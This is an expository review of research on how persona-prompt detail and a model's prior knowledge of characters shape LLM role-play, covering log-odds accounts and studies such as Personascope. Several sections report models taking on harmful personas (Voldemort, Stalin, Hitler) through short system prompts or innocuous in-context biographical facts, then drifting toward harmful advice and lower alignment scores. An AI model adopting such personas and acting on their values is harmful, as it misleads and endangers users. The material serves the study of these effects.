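# How the detail of a persona prompt and a model's prior knowledge of a character shape role-play

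## What are a persona prompt and a pretraining prior, and why might they interact?

A persona prompt is text that tells a language model which character to play. It can be as short as "You are Sherlock Holmes", or it can spend several pages describing an invented woman's job, temper, quarrel with her sister and way of ending sentences. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open using what it learned in training. It learned a great deal about Holmes and nothing about the invented woman, though its training text included many people like her.

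A model's behaviour in a role has two sources, the description in the prompt and the model's prior knowledge of the character. If a famous character's name is enough to produce most of the behaviour, a long description adds little. A made-up character can be as convincing as a famous one if the behaviour comes mostly from the description. The value of a description may also depend on how well the model already knows the character. This dependence is an interaction, and few experiments have tested for it properly.

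### From predicting text to playing a part

A language model is first pretrained to predict text. A developer adjusts its parameters on an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads until, given the start of a document, it assigns high probability to what comes next. Much of that writing is by or about people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the rest of a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama, and predicting a forum thread requires some model of every participant. The same ability is enough for role-play, because when the opening of a text introduces a character, the most likely continuation is what that character would say or do.

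An experimenter has to set the scene for a base model, which is a model straight out of pretraining, by writing a document for it to continue. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses a short description of a man called Alex, followed by a hypothetical situation that opens with "If Alex", and the model continues from there.

The chat models that most people use have also gone through post-training: instruction tuning on example dialogues, preference training on judgements of which reply is better, and reinforcement learning. This produces the default assistant persona, the helpful character that a chat model plays unless asked to play another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a model's range of characters already exists before post-training. They prompted models to play 275 roles, recorded the internal activations, and worked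 out the main dimensions along which the roles differ. They repeated the analysis on the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, and found nearly identical dimensions. Although this comparison covers only one model, and the base version only read answers that the post-trained version had written, it suggests that the range of characters comes from pretraining and that post-training makes one of them the default.

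Post-training also does much to turn dispositions into behavior. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers tried to instil values in the assistant persona from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, their model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

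A persona prompt is given to the model after training, when somebody uses it. It normally goes in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions and comes before the conversation. Gemma-3-27B has no separate place for a system prompt, so *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) puts the persona text at the start of the user's message instead. Either way, the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. It supplies some facts, and the model has to rely on its training to work out what follows from them. The model also doesn't always drop its default assistant persona when the prompt requests another character.

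Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, develop this picture into a hypothesis called the persona selection model. Pretraining leaves a model able to simulate many characters, post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, and that character's traits largely predict how the AI assistant behaves. They do not claim that the idea is original, and they are unsure how complete it is. Some of their own observations fit badly with a strict version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one it tends to avoid. The model continued with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. The base model was typically near even. Much of the supporting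 evidence was also already in the literature, which makes it weaker support than a prediction made in advance. Role-play research depends only on the more modest part of the hypothesis, that a prompt selects and adjusts characters the model could already simulate.

### What a description fixes

Specification density is the number of distinct facts or constraints a persona prompt sets for the character. Longer prompts usually set more, but a long prompt can still set only a few. The sample description of an evil Alex uses 54 words to establish about three facts: he means to hurt people, he plans it carefully, and he enjoys it. Much of the rest is affective vocabulary, words that carry emotion or evaluation, such as "chillingly" and "malice". Such words might change a model's behaviour regardless of the facts they accompany.

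Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, built 211 character profiles and counted the words and facts in each. They used a language model to break the profiles into atomic facts, meaning single small statements. Depending on the type of character, profiles averaged 550 to 620 words and 135 to 160 facts, or roughly one fact for every four words. They also had a model rewrite each profile from a form with 28 labelled fields into continuous prose. The average length rose from 590 words to 600, while the average number of facts stayed the same.

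Facts also differ in how directly they bear on the behaviour an experimenter measures. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives the model a persona with a high or low appetite for risk, then has it choose which of two sales regions to take on and which of two phone cases to use. The persona's appetite for risk should affect the choice of region but not the choice of phone case. A prompt with a hundred facts about music, food and childhood might be dense and still have no effect on the choice of region.

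Some evidence suggests that the relevance of context matters more than its length, though it comes from work on simulating real individuals, not from role-play. In *HugAgent* (2025), models had to infer what a person believed and, separately, how that person's beliefs would change. More context tended to help with the first task, but the largest gain was 5.2 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More context showed little sign of helping with the second task, where performance depended on a few informative pieces of evidence. In two topics, longer context made the models more confident in wrong answers.

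Replacing a one-line persona prompt with a full page changes its length, facts and relevance together, and usually its emotional tone as well. Any of these changes could cause a difference in the model's behaviour.

### What the model expects beforehand

The pretraining prior is what the model already expects of a character, or of that kind of character, before it reads the description. A known character is a real or fictional figure whom the pretraining text covers extensively. An invented character is one that researchers made up for a study, so the model has no specific knowledge of it. The model can still have expectations about that kind of character, however. Jun and colleagues started their 102 invented characters from sampled demographic attributes, a personality trait and a story genre, and pretraining text contains many associations with all of these.

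Researchers can roughly separate the influence of the persona prompt from that of the pretraining prior by changing what the prompt includes. A name-only prompt gives the character's name, and perhaps the work it comes from, with no description. A trait-only prompt describes the character without naming it. Anonymisation removes the name from a full prompt so that the model must rely on the description. It works less well the more the description reveals who the character is. For example, a model could recognise Sherlock Holmes from a description of a violinist who uses cocaine and solves crimes from Baker Street.

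Prior strength is how strongly a model favours one behaviour over the alternatives before the prompt describes the character. It depends on both the character and the behaviour, so a model may be able to recite hundreds of facts about Holmes and still favour no phone case over another when asked which he would pick.

Popularity is the easiest but crudest measure of prior strength. Jun and colleagues took their 109 known characters from 34 renowned films, dramas and animated works, which is a reasonable way to find characters that a model has probably read about, but popularity with audiences is only a proxy for coverage in text. Counting how often a name occurs in the training text measures coverage more directly. However, it requires access to that text, which many developers do not give, and a simple count cannot separate one John Watson from another. A researcher can also ask the model,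 with no description in the prompt, who the character's friends are, how the story ends, or what happened in a particular scene, and score the answers. This tests the model under study directly, but it measures only knowledge, and a model that can state that a character is cruel may still play him gently.

### How the two might add up

The simplest account of how name and description combine comes from Bayes' rule. Treat the model as if it held a degree of belief that the character would behave in some particular way, call it B. The natural unit for this is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of B. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, log-odds of 2 mean 88%, and log-odds of −2 mean 12%. In these units, updating on evidence is plain addition:

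log-odds of B, given name and description = log-odds of B, given the name + evidence from the description

The evidence term is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the description if the character is disposed to B divided by its probability if the character is not. A description that is equally probable in both cases has a ratio of 1 and adds 0.

In a made-up example, a known name gives log-odds of 2, an invented name gives log-odds of 0, and the same description adds 1.5 to each.

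| | Sparse prompt (name only) | Dense prompt (name and description) | Gain from density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known character | 2.0 (88%) | 3.5 (97%) | 1.5 (9 points) |
| Invented character | 0.0 (50%) | 1.5 (82%) | 1.5 (32 points) |

The description has exactly the same effect on both characters in log-odds, but in percentages its effect seems three and a half times as large for the invented one, because the known character starts at 88% and has little room to rise. The same thing often happens in medical statistics. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* explains that a constant effect in log-odds changes a probability most when the log-odds are near zero, and hardly at all towards the extremes. *Discourse on measurement* makes the same point about memory, where influences that simply add up in the strength of a memory can look like an interaction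 when psychologists measure rates of recall. The apparent interaction can even change sign. If the known character started at log-odds of −0.75, leaning slightly against the behaviour, the same description would raise the probability from 32% to 68%, a gain of 36 points, and fame would seem to make descriptions more effective.

The example is unrealistic because it gives the description the same 1.5 for both characters, whereas both probabilities in the evidence term should take the name into account. If a prompt names Holmes, adding that he is observant gives the model very little new information, but the same sentence about an invented detective is new. A description of a known character should therefore usually add less than 1.5, and how much less depends on how many of its facts the name already implied. If it added only 0.5, the known character would go from 88% to 92%. *Belief or Circuitry?*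 (2026) uses a related idea in a model of how language models learn a graph's structure from examples, which includes a parameter for diminishing returns from correlated observations. That work isn't about personas, but the same reasoning applies.

Whether language models behave anything like this is an empirical matter. The closest test is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no questions answered as, say, a psychopath or a moral nihilist would answer them, and measured how probable the persona's answer to a new question became. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations, and treated it as a change in the prior. Their equation for the log-odds of the persona is

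log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the prior, m the strength of the steering, N the number of examples, and a, γ and α constants fitted to the data, with α making each further example count for less. Predictions for data left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas. Steering towards a persona meant that the model needed fewer examples to adopt it, much as one would expect of a stronger prior.

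This is good evidence that influences on a persona can add up in log-odds, but Bigelow and colleagues tested steering and examples of answers rather than a character's name and description. They used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, considered only whether a persona was present or absent, and fitted averages over many prompts.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) offers looser support. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question about looking at the stars under prompts for a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The researchers measured how surprising each answer was to the same model under an ordinary prompt. At the start, the answers were much more surprising under the ordinary prompt than under the matching role prompt, but the difference shrank as the text went on. The researchers speculate that the model's belief shifts from the Assistant to the role. A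 model that merely picked up the style of the preceding sentences would probably show the same pattern.

There is also evidence against the additive account. *BED-LLM* (2025) studies models that gather information by asking questions, and reports that a model often formed beliefs inconsistent with the earlier questions and answers in its context. Proper Bayesian updating would not allow this, so the additive account is best used as a baseline for measuring how far models depart from it.

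### The four-cell comparison

Testing for an interaction takes four conditions: a known character with a sparse prompt, the same character with a dense one, and an invented character with each. The quantity of interest is the interaction contrast, the gain from density for known characters minus the gain from density for invented ones:

(known, dense − known, sparse) − (invented, dense − invented, sparse)

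Clinical researchers use the same calculation when they test two treatments at once. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives one version for response rates and another for odds ratios. A contrast of zero means that denser description has the same effect for both kinds of character, and a negative contrast means that it helps invented characters more.

In the illustrative example, the contrast is 9 − 32 = −23 percentage points, but zero in log-odds. If the known character's description instead added only 0.5 in log-odds, because the name already implied most of it, the contrast would be −1 in log-odds, a real interaction. In percentage points, it would move only from −23 to about −27. The two cases would therefore be hard to tell apart in a study that reports only percentages.

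Converting to log-odds helps, but the estimates become noisy near the ceiling. With 100 responses, going from 97 in character to 98 shifts the log-odds by about 0.4, more than a quarter of the whole effect in the example. It is better to choose behaviours for which the known character's starting probability is well below 1. Many studies use scores instead of probabilities, such as persuasiveness or a judge's rating of fidelity, which is how closely the model's behaviour matches the character as the prompt or the source work defines it. Rating scales have ceilings too, and no agreed conversion removes them.

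The contrast could also be positive. If a name is obscure or ambiguous, a few facts may be enough for the model to identify the character and draw on everything else it learned about them. Given the same facts about an invented person, the model could add only general associations. This effect should be more common for half-known figures than for famous ones, so in a study that sorts characters only into known and invented, two opposite effects could cancel out.

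Most comparisons test only some combinations of prompt detail and prior knowledge. Jun and colleagues compared known with invented characters, but all their profiles were dense. On PersonaGym, a test in which the model answers interview questions in character, the two groups' average scores differed by at most 0.07 for any of five models. Perhaps a 550-word profile removes a difference that would appear if the prompt gave only a name, or perhaps there was no difference to remove. We can't tell which without also testing both groups with sparse prompts.

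## What does a well-known name give the model by itself?

A prompt that gives only a well-known character's name leaves the model with little except what it learned about the character in pretraining, so it is the simplest way to test how much the name can supply. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) provides the clearest direct comparison. It gave a model the names of fictional characters without their traits, and then the traits without the names.

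### The same characters by name and by traits

Saim and Jiang study emotional labour, the effort people put into managing the feelings they show. In surface acting, a person puts on a different emotion while the original one persists. In deep acting, the person changes the feeling itself, perhaps by looking at the situation from somebody else's side. In genuine expression, the person shows what they feel. Saim and Jiang built 500 short scenarios, each with one response of each kind, using GPT-5.4 for the drafting. In one scenario, somebody is afraid of bullies at work while a newer colleague watches. The surface actor gives a short laugh with shaking hands. The deep actor calms down by reasoning that the bullies' words are about the bullies' own problems. In the genuine response, the person steps back and tells the bullies to stop, in a breaking voice.

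The characters came from an online project where the public rates fictional characters on 500 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as cruel and kind. Saim and Jiang kept 40 pairs that match an established list of personality words, then picked 50 characters whose ratings differed as much as possible. They range from very famous characters, like Snow White and Hannibal Lecter, to ones that probably appear much less often in a model's training text, like Jules Louden from *The Cabin in the Woods*.

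GPT-5.4 then made its choices in 50 of the scenarios under three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Surface acting | Deep acting | Genuine expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 10.0% | 68.0% | 22.0% |
| Name and source work only | 29.5% | 36.6% | 34.0% |
| 40 adjective scores, no name | 20.5% | 36.9% | 42.6% |

Both kinds of persona prompt cut deep acting by about 31 percentage points, but the name shifted more of those choices to surface acting, while the traits shifted more to genuine expression. A name and a title moved the model about as far from its default as a 40-item personality profile did, though in a somewhat different direction. The round percentages in the first row suggest that the model answered each scenario only once without a persona. If so, the 68% is 34 choices out of 50 and could be off by 13 points either way. The exact size of the shifts is therefore uncertain, but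 they are much larger than this error.

Saim and Jiang interpret the last row as evidence that trait content selectively suppresses surface acting. This is true only relative to the name-only prompt. Compared with no persona, the trait scores raised surface acting from 10% to 20.5%.

The model could also have played individual characters differently under the two prompts, even though the totals for deep acting are nearly equal. Suppose that, given only names, it chose deep acting every time for one character and never for another. If the trait scores reversed this pattern, the total would be 50% in both conditions even though every choice had changed. Measuring how far name and traits agree would require comparing the choices character by character, and the paper doesn't give that breakdown for these prompts.

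It does give some results for individual characters from the main experiment, in which GPT-5.4 saw the name and the scores together. As Tuvok, the self-controlled Vulcan officer in *Star Trek: Voyager*, the model chose deep acting 98% of the time. As Ava Coleman, the school principal in *Abbott Elementary*, it split its choices 31/35/33. Saim and Jiang summarise such spreads with Shannon entropy. Scaled to run from 0 to 1 for three options, it is

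H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3

where the p's are the shares of the three strategies. H is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it divides its choices evenly. The published percentages work out at about 0.13 for Tuvok and almost exactly 1 for Coleman. So the model does tell characters apart, but these results can't say which source it used. Tuvok is well known for mastering his emotions, and his ratings also give him 91 out of 100 for conscientiousness, a trait that went with deep acting across the 50 characters. High entropy is ambiguous as well. Coleman may be someone who reacts differently to different situations, or the model may have no settled idea of what she would do.

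With both name and scores in the prompt, GPT-5.4 chose deep acting about 51% of the time over all 500 scenarios. This is odd because each source alone had lowered the rate to about 37%, so the two together should have given 37% or less, whether their effects added up or were completely redundant. However, the 50 scenarios in the smaller test may not be typical of the 500, and the totals average over characters whose rates moved in opposite directions. Settling this would require running all the prompts on the same scenarios.

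Saim and Jiang also tested the pretraining prior more directly by giving five models only a character's name and source work and having them fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as that character. GPT-5.4's answers were very consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items for one trait agree with each other, was between 0.95 and 0.98 for the five traits, compared with 0.70 to 0.95 for the public's adjective ratings. The questionnaire's items are closer to paraphrases of one another than the adjectives are, which would raise alpha anyway. But the result is also what one would expect if a name leads the model to portray a more consistent character than the one viewers see.

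Saim and Jiang had worried that a bare name might evoke a different personality in each model. Some indirect evidence against this is that the models agreed more on which strategy to choose when their prompts contained the questionnaire answers than when they contained the public's ratings. For the pair that agreed most, GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B, Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.55 with the questionnaire answers and 0.40 with the ratings. However, only GPT-5.4 was tested with names alone, and it had also generated the answer options. The test included no invented characters, and adjectives such as "cruel" and "warm" are also affective vocabulary.

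### Claiming to be Voldemort and acting like him

Handling an awkward moment at work is a mild test of a role. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Lord Voldemort, Joseph Stalin and Darth Vader, whose values are much further from the assistant's, with Marie Curie as a harmless control. The test has 30 items, and GPT-4.1 judges the answers. Most items count towards two scores, each from 0 to 1.

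Persona-adoption depth measures how fully the model identifies as the character. It combines five results: whether the model introduces itself as the character, whether it avoids saying it is an AI, whether it avoids acknowledging that it is playing a role, whether it stays in character when told to stop, and whether the character or the assistant dominates when the model describes how the two are related. Value drift measures how far the model's behaviour moves towards harm. Five of its six components concern harmful requests and questions about values, and the sixth is whether the model, in character, claims to know things the character couldn't. A model that adopted all of Marie Curie's values would still score close to zero, so value drift is informative only for characters with bad values.

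Berczi and colleagues produced Voldemort in GPT-4.1 in four ways:

| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Persona-adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical facts in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with a trigger tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions gave nearly the same answer when asked who they were, but they differed when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The version with facts in its context refused to help. The plainly fine-tuned version suggested finding compromising information about them, and the system-prompt version, speaking as Voldemort, advised turning the public against them. So a model's claim to be a character is poor evidence that it will behave like that character. The reverse inference seems safer, since no combination of model, character and method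 produced large value drift with little depth.

The system prompt also did at least as well as plain fine-tuning on every identity measure for Voldemort and Stalin, which surprised Berczi and colleagues. Fine-tuning did better on a few measures of value drift.

In their robustness checks, Berczi and colleagues tried four prompts that told GPT-4.1 to role-play Voldemort or stay in character. Depth ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 and value drift from 0.56 to 0.66. When the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort.", depth was still 0.85, but value drift fell to 0.18. They conclude that the instruction to answer in character, not the name alone, brings Voldemort's values into the model's behaviour.

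That instruction contains no information about Voldemort, though. One of the four prompts just asks for a role-play of Voldemort from the Harry Potter series for the rest of the conversation, and it produced a value drift of 0.56. GPT-4.1 must have got the values from what it had already learned about him. It seems more likely that the name gives the model access to the whole character, and the instruction affects how much of the character appears in the answers. A longer prompt could therefore beat a bare name without adding any facts about the character. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one character, one model and one version of the bare-name prompt. Still, studies that compare "You are X" with a full page of description may be wrong to credit the description with the whole difference.

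The same names produced less depth in other models. Under system prompts, depth was 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely refused the identity questions outright, but mostly answered them as itself. It introduced itself as Voldemort at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. A lack of training text about Voldemort is very unlikely to be the reason. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training suppresses such personas, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A persona also doesn't have to be famous for a model to adopt it deeply. A short seed text led GPT-4o to take on an obscure mystical persona called Spiral at a depth of 0.81, and in that persona it still refused all 40 harmful requests.

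These scores depend on how the questions are worded. An early version of the test used leading questions, and several results shrank or vanished when Berczi and colleagues replaced them with open ones. The rate at which Voldemort justified his claims from within the story fell from 0.94 to 0.55. The tag-triggered model's score on a probe with an instruction to step out of character fell from 0.80 to 0.00. The published headline scores use the open questions. Most of them use only 8 samples per item, but those for the four versions of Voldemort in the table use 32. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave almost the same depths and a slightly lower value drift for the system prompt, 0.58 instead of 0.64.

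One reader of the post doubted that a prompt could match fine-tuning, citing a paper that reports a large gap between the two on adversarial prompts. The reader also wondered whether a 70-billion-parameter model simply follows system prompts better than an 8-billion-parameter one. Personascope does pressure the model somewhat, but mostly by asking it to step out of the role, which is much milder than a determined attack.

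In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five generic types, such as an Athenian chronicler. They wrote a statement of an outdated belief for the character, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, and then objected that many experts disagree. After elaborate character training, the model stood by the belief 62% of the time, compared with 14% after ordinary fine-tuning on answers in character and even less with only a prompt. Model size can't explain this gap, because all the versions came from the same model. The result doesn't contradict Personascope, which compared prompts only with lighter fine-tuning and mainly measured identity. But it suggests that a model is less likely to stand by a character's beliefs when the role comes from a name and a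 short instruction than when it comes from thorough training.

The model's internal activations are consistent with this. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the activations whether the model treats a statement as true. With a system prompt, the model readily spoke as Darwin, but the probes still placed his outdated beliefs close to other false statements. The researchers acknowledge that such probes may partly track how plausible a statement sounds. If the probes are even roughly right, a name changes what the model says much more than what it treats as true.

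### Calling up a figure without the name

A prompt can also bring in a known character without naming anyone. The post *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on a small number of harmless questions and answers about a historical figure, with no single answer identifying him. The model still took on his persona, and its answers to unrelated questions about ethics and everyday life also changed, sometimes in harmful ways. Betley and colleagues called this weird generalisation.

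Berczi and colleagues found that the model doesn't have to be trained on the facts. They placed biographical questions and answers about Adolf Hitler in the context of Llama-3.3-70B, on topics such as his favourite music, daily habits and birthplace near the German border. They then asked the model for its name, birthplace, year of birth and parents' names, using 100 questions for each number of facts. It answered as Hitler half the time with about six facts and nearly always with 15.

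The log-odds account predicts this sharp rise. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the odds start at a million to one against the speaker being Hitler, and that each fact is ten times as likely to be true of him as of somebody else. The probability that the speaker is Hitler is then 1% after four facts, 9% after five, 50% after six, 91% after seven and 99% after eight. Real facts overlap, but the equation from Bigelow and colleagues allows for this, and Berczi and colleagues report that it fits their curve well.

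Once the model had identified the man, it also drew on other information it had about him. On five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its average alignment score fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. Elsewhere, the same post gives 20 to 30 for 32 facts. The drop was smaller on a broader set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74, because many covered subjects where the persona made little difference. Since the facts in the context were innocuous, the harmful opinions must have come from what the model learned in pretraining.

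*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) develops a defence against such contexts, and first tests an undefended Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. The test used facts about 44 well-known figures, 24 of them harmful and 20 benign. With 32 facts, the model identified as the harmful figures 93% of the time and as the benign ones 97% of the time. Its average alignment score was 11 for the harmful figures and 90 for the benign ones, so its behaviour after adopting an identity depended on whose identity it was.

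This test is much smaller than the one by Berczi and colleagues, who asked five questions about identity 20 times each. Here the model was asked two questions about identity and two about values for each figure, three times each. One of the values questions offered a choice between 100 strangers and absolute power, which is well suited to eliciting a tyrant's values. One result also seems to conflict with Personascope's finding that values don't shift unless identity does. Given facts about Hitler, the model identified as him only 50% of the time, yet its alignment score was 0. With so few answers per figure, this could be chance, or the model may sometimes take on a figure's outlook without using his name.

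Fine-tuning on such facts seems to leave a persona that is harder to remove. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, then filled its context with ordinary assistant answers, such as that an AI has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the assistant answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the answers recovered 14%. They describe training as shifting the prior until a limited amount of context can no longer outweigh it.

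A persona that comes from context alone may be different in kind. Another reader tried 15 of the Hitler facts on Llama-3.3-70B and found that it sometimes remarked that someone seemed to be compiling a profile of a person. Berczi and colleagues had seen the same behaviour. They replied that the models infer that the user wants a persona and then try to identify which one, so the effect in context is "largely role-play". The facts may therefore work much like a name-only prompt, except that the model has to infer the name.

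The method depends on the examples pointing to a particular figure. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no persona in context, even with up to 90 examples, although Betley and colleagues had used the same lists successfully in fine-tuning. Some well-known figures were harder to evoke than others. With 32 examples, facts about American presidents led to president-like answers 40 to 60% of the time. The Terminator is a killer in the 1984 film and a protector in the sequel. With a single example using the 1984 date, 44% of GPT-4.1's answers were evil, although it had been less affected by the Hitler facts than Llama.

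Sturgeon and colleagues used the same method on their 15 personas and got much weaker results on average. Llama-3.3-70B identified as the intended persona 0.3% of the time with 4 facts, 25% with 10 and 50% with 32, compared with 100% when a system prompt named the character and described their era and manner. Rates differed widely between personas, at 80 to 100% for the more famous characters and 0% for the more obscure ones. Sturgeon and colleagues don't report the rate for each persona or say how they judged fame, and five of the fifteen were generic types rather than specific people. If those five account for most of the zeros, the split depends more on whether there was anyone to recognise than on how famous they were. The facts about obscure figures may also have been less distinctive.

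Even facts about the wrong people had some effect on Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues replaced each persona's facts with a random mixture from the other fourteen. They then compared the probes' scores for falsehoods that people of the persona's time believed with their scores for falsehoods those people would have rejected. Llama's scores shifted in favour of the period beliefs by 0.88 with the right facts and by 0.67 with the mixed facts. Most of the shift therefore came from a general impression of somebody from the past, and the particular person added a little. In the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, the right facts gave a shift of 1.18 and the mixed facts gave none in that direction, so the importance of the particular person seems to vary from model to model.

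## What does a longer or more detailed description add?

A model has no prior knowledge of an invented character, so anything specific about her has to come from the prompt. The blogger guive, in *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, argues that about 300 words are too few for this, however skilled the role-player, and that the model falls back on crude stereotypes. For a character like Batman, a short description can usefully supplement what the model already knows.

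### Three hundred words and a whole story

The argument rests on an informal test. While working on a story, guive gave a model a 300-word description of the main character and told it to reply as she would. The description mentioned that she was half French, and in its first reply the model brought up wine and cheese for no apparent reason. When the prompt contained the full story instead, the model played her very well, even in situations far removed from the plot.

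The comparison with known characters comes from Character.ai, a service where people chat with characters, mostly from films, games and books. Users describe each character on a sheet of about the same length, which includes some example dialogue. Some of these characters are pretty good, even though the service's models were much weaker than the ones guive used. The post attributes their quality to what the models learned in pretraining, mainly from fan fiction.

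The test doesn't establish this hypothesis, though it is reasonable. It involved one invented character, and the only judge was her author. The full story was much longer than the description, but it also replaced a summary with scenes in which she speaks and acts. A 300-word prompt made of well-chosen scenes might have worked, or several thousand words of summary might have failed. The known characters were also the better ones from a very large collection, and different models played them from different prompts. The test didn't include giving the same model a 300-word description of a known character such as Batman.

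A 300-word description can also hold about 75 facts if it is as dense as the profiles by Jun and colleagues. Those profiles were about twice as long, and with them, invented characters scored almost the same as known ones on PersonaGym. Perhaps 600 words are enough and 300 are not, or perhaps PersonaGym's questions rarely expose a stereotype.

The wine and cheese also suggest that the model gave one fact too much weight, which is a different problem from having too few facts. Writers usually mention a detail because it matters, so a model trained on their writing may treat every detail in a short description as something to use. If so, adding facts would help partly by making each one stand out less. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the success of the full story.

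The post's second example is an assistant, xAI's chatbot Grok, which in July 2025 called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages. guive gave the base version of Llama 3.1 part of Grok's published system prompt, along with dialogues built from replies to a post by Elon Musk. The system prompt called for a "maximally based" AI ("based" is internet slang of praise, common on the right). The model reproduced Grok's answers. A commenter objected that the stand-in names, "Grak" and "XYZAI", invited a parody of Grok. The behaviour still appeared with the name Elvira and an invented company, but it took more tries, so the name may have contributed. However, the dialogues themselves contained offensive opinions, so this is poor evidence that a model turns to stereotypes when it lacks detail.

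### More detail, much the same output

Controlled comparisons have mostly found that detail has small effects, though they vary detail over a much narrower range. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested whether detailed personas make a model's writing more varied, as developers who generate training data with personas often assume.

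The researchers took 100 detailed personas from a large public collection and cut each one down to its first clause. For example, "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 then answered 100 creative-writing prompts with each version of every persona, and also without a persona. The researchers measured variety partly by how much a compression program could shrink the combined answers, since repetitive text shrinks more. DeepSeek-V3's answers shrank by a factor of 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with the short personas and 2.27 with the detailed ones, so two-thirds of the small gain in variety came from the first clause. For Llama, the factor was 2.77 without a persona and 2.71 with either version. Limiting the length of Llama's answers had a larger effect, lowering the factor to 2.57 without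 a persona.

The detailed personas also produced a slightly wider spread of reading levels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are little evidence of what a full page of description would do, because the "fine-grained" example is only 14 words long. The job title also implies most of what the example adds. Any PR manager has insights into public relations strategy and press releases, so only the mention of influencers is new information. Variety is also a different goal from fidelity, because a model that played repetitive characters perfectly might repeat itself more.

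*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used richer descriptions, but to simulate ordinary users of websites and apps. In a first-click test, people see a picture of a screen and choose where they would click first to complete a task. The researchers had GPT-4.1 take part in 12 such studies from real design work, with 45 tasks and 3,431 human participants. In one condition, the prompt described the real sample's age, gender, education, personality scores and experience with the subject. In another, the personas were nondescript.

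Clicks did not differ significantly between the specific and generic personas. The specific personas gave slightly more varied answers to the multiple-choice and rating questions that followed, with an entropy of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for the generic personas. Real people scored 0.72, slightly closer to the generic personas. Even the specific personas' clicks matched real people's poorly, with significantly different distributions in 53% of tasks.

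The prompt in this comparison described a whole population rather than an individual character, and the model estimated how many of its members would click on each element. Kuric and colleagues also gave the model one exact profile at a time. These simulated participants differed in age, personality and experience, but nearly all of them clicked in the same place. They chose an average of 1.16 different elements per task, while real participants chose 9.00. The researchers suspect that the model treats a click as a question with a correct answer, which would leave the profile little to influence. They did not test individual personas without details, so it isn't clear whether the profiles had any effect.

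The model could still give too much weight to an incidental word. One task mentioned a family making plans, and some simulated participants praised an ordinary web page as family-friendly, much as the half-French character brought up cheese. Kuric and colleagues ran each condition only once, after trial runs showed little variation. They also work for UXtweak, which runs a user research platform and may have a commercial interest in showing that models can't replace human participants.

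### Details that matter and details that shouldn't

If extra detail works by giving the model relevant information, relevant details should change its behaviour and irrelevant ones should not. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictions with nine open models on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each persona had a single attribute, which was either irrelevant (a first name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour) or relevant (related to education or expertise).

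For the irrelevant attributes, the researchers compared each model's accuracy without a persona to its lowest accuracy under any of the 12 names or any of the six colours. The difference was significant in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the attribute, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. The lowest of 12 scores will often be low by chance, so these percentages overstate the effect of a typical name. But in a regression over all the models and tasks, irrelevant personas still lowered accuracy on average.

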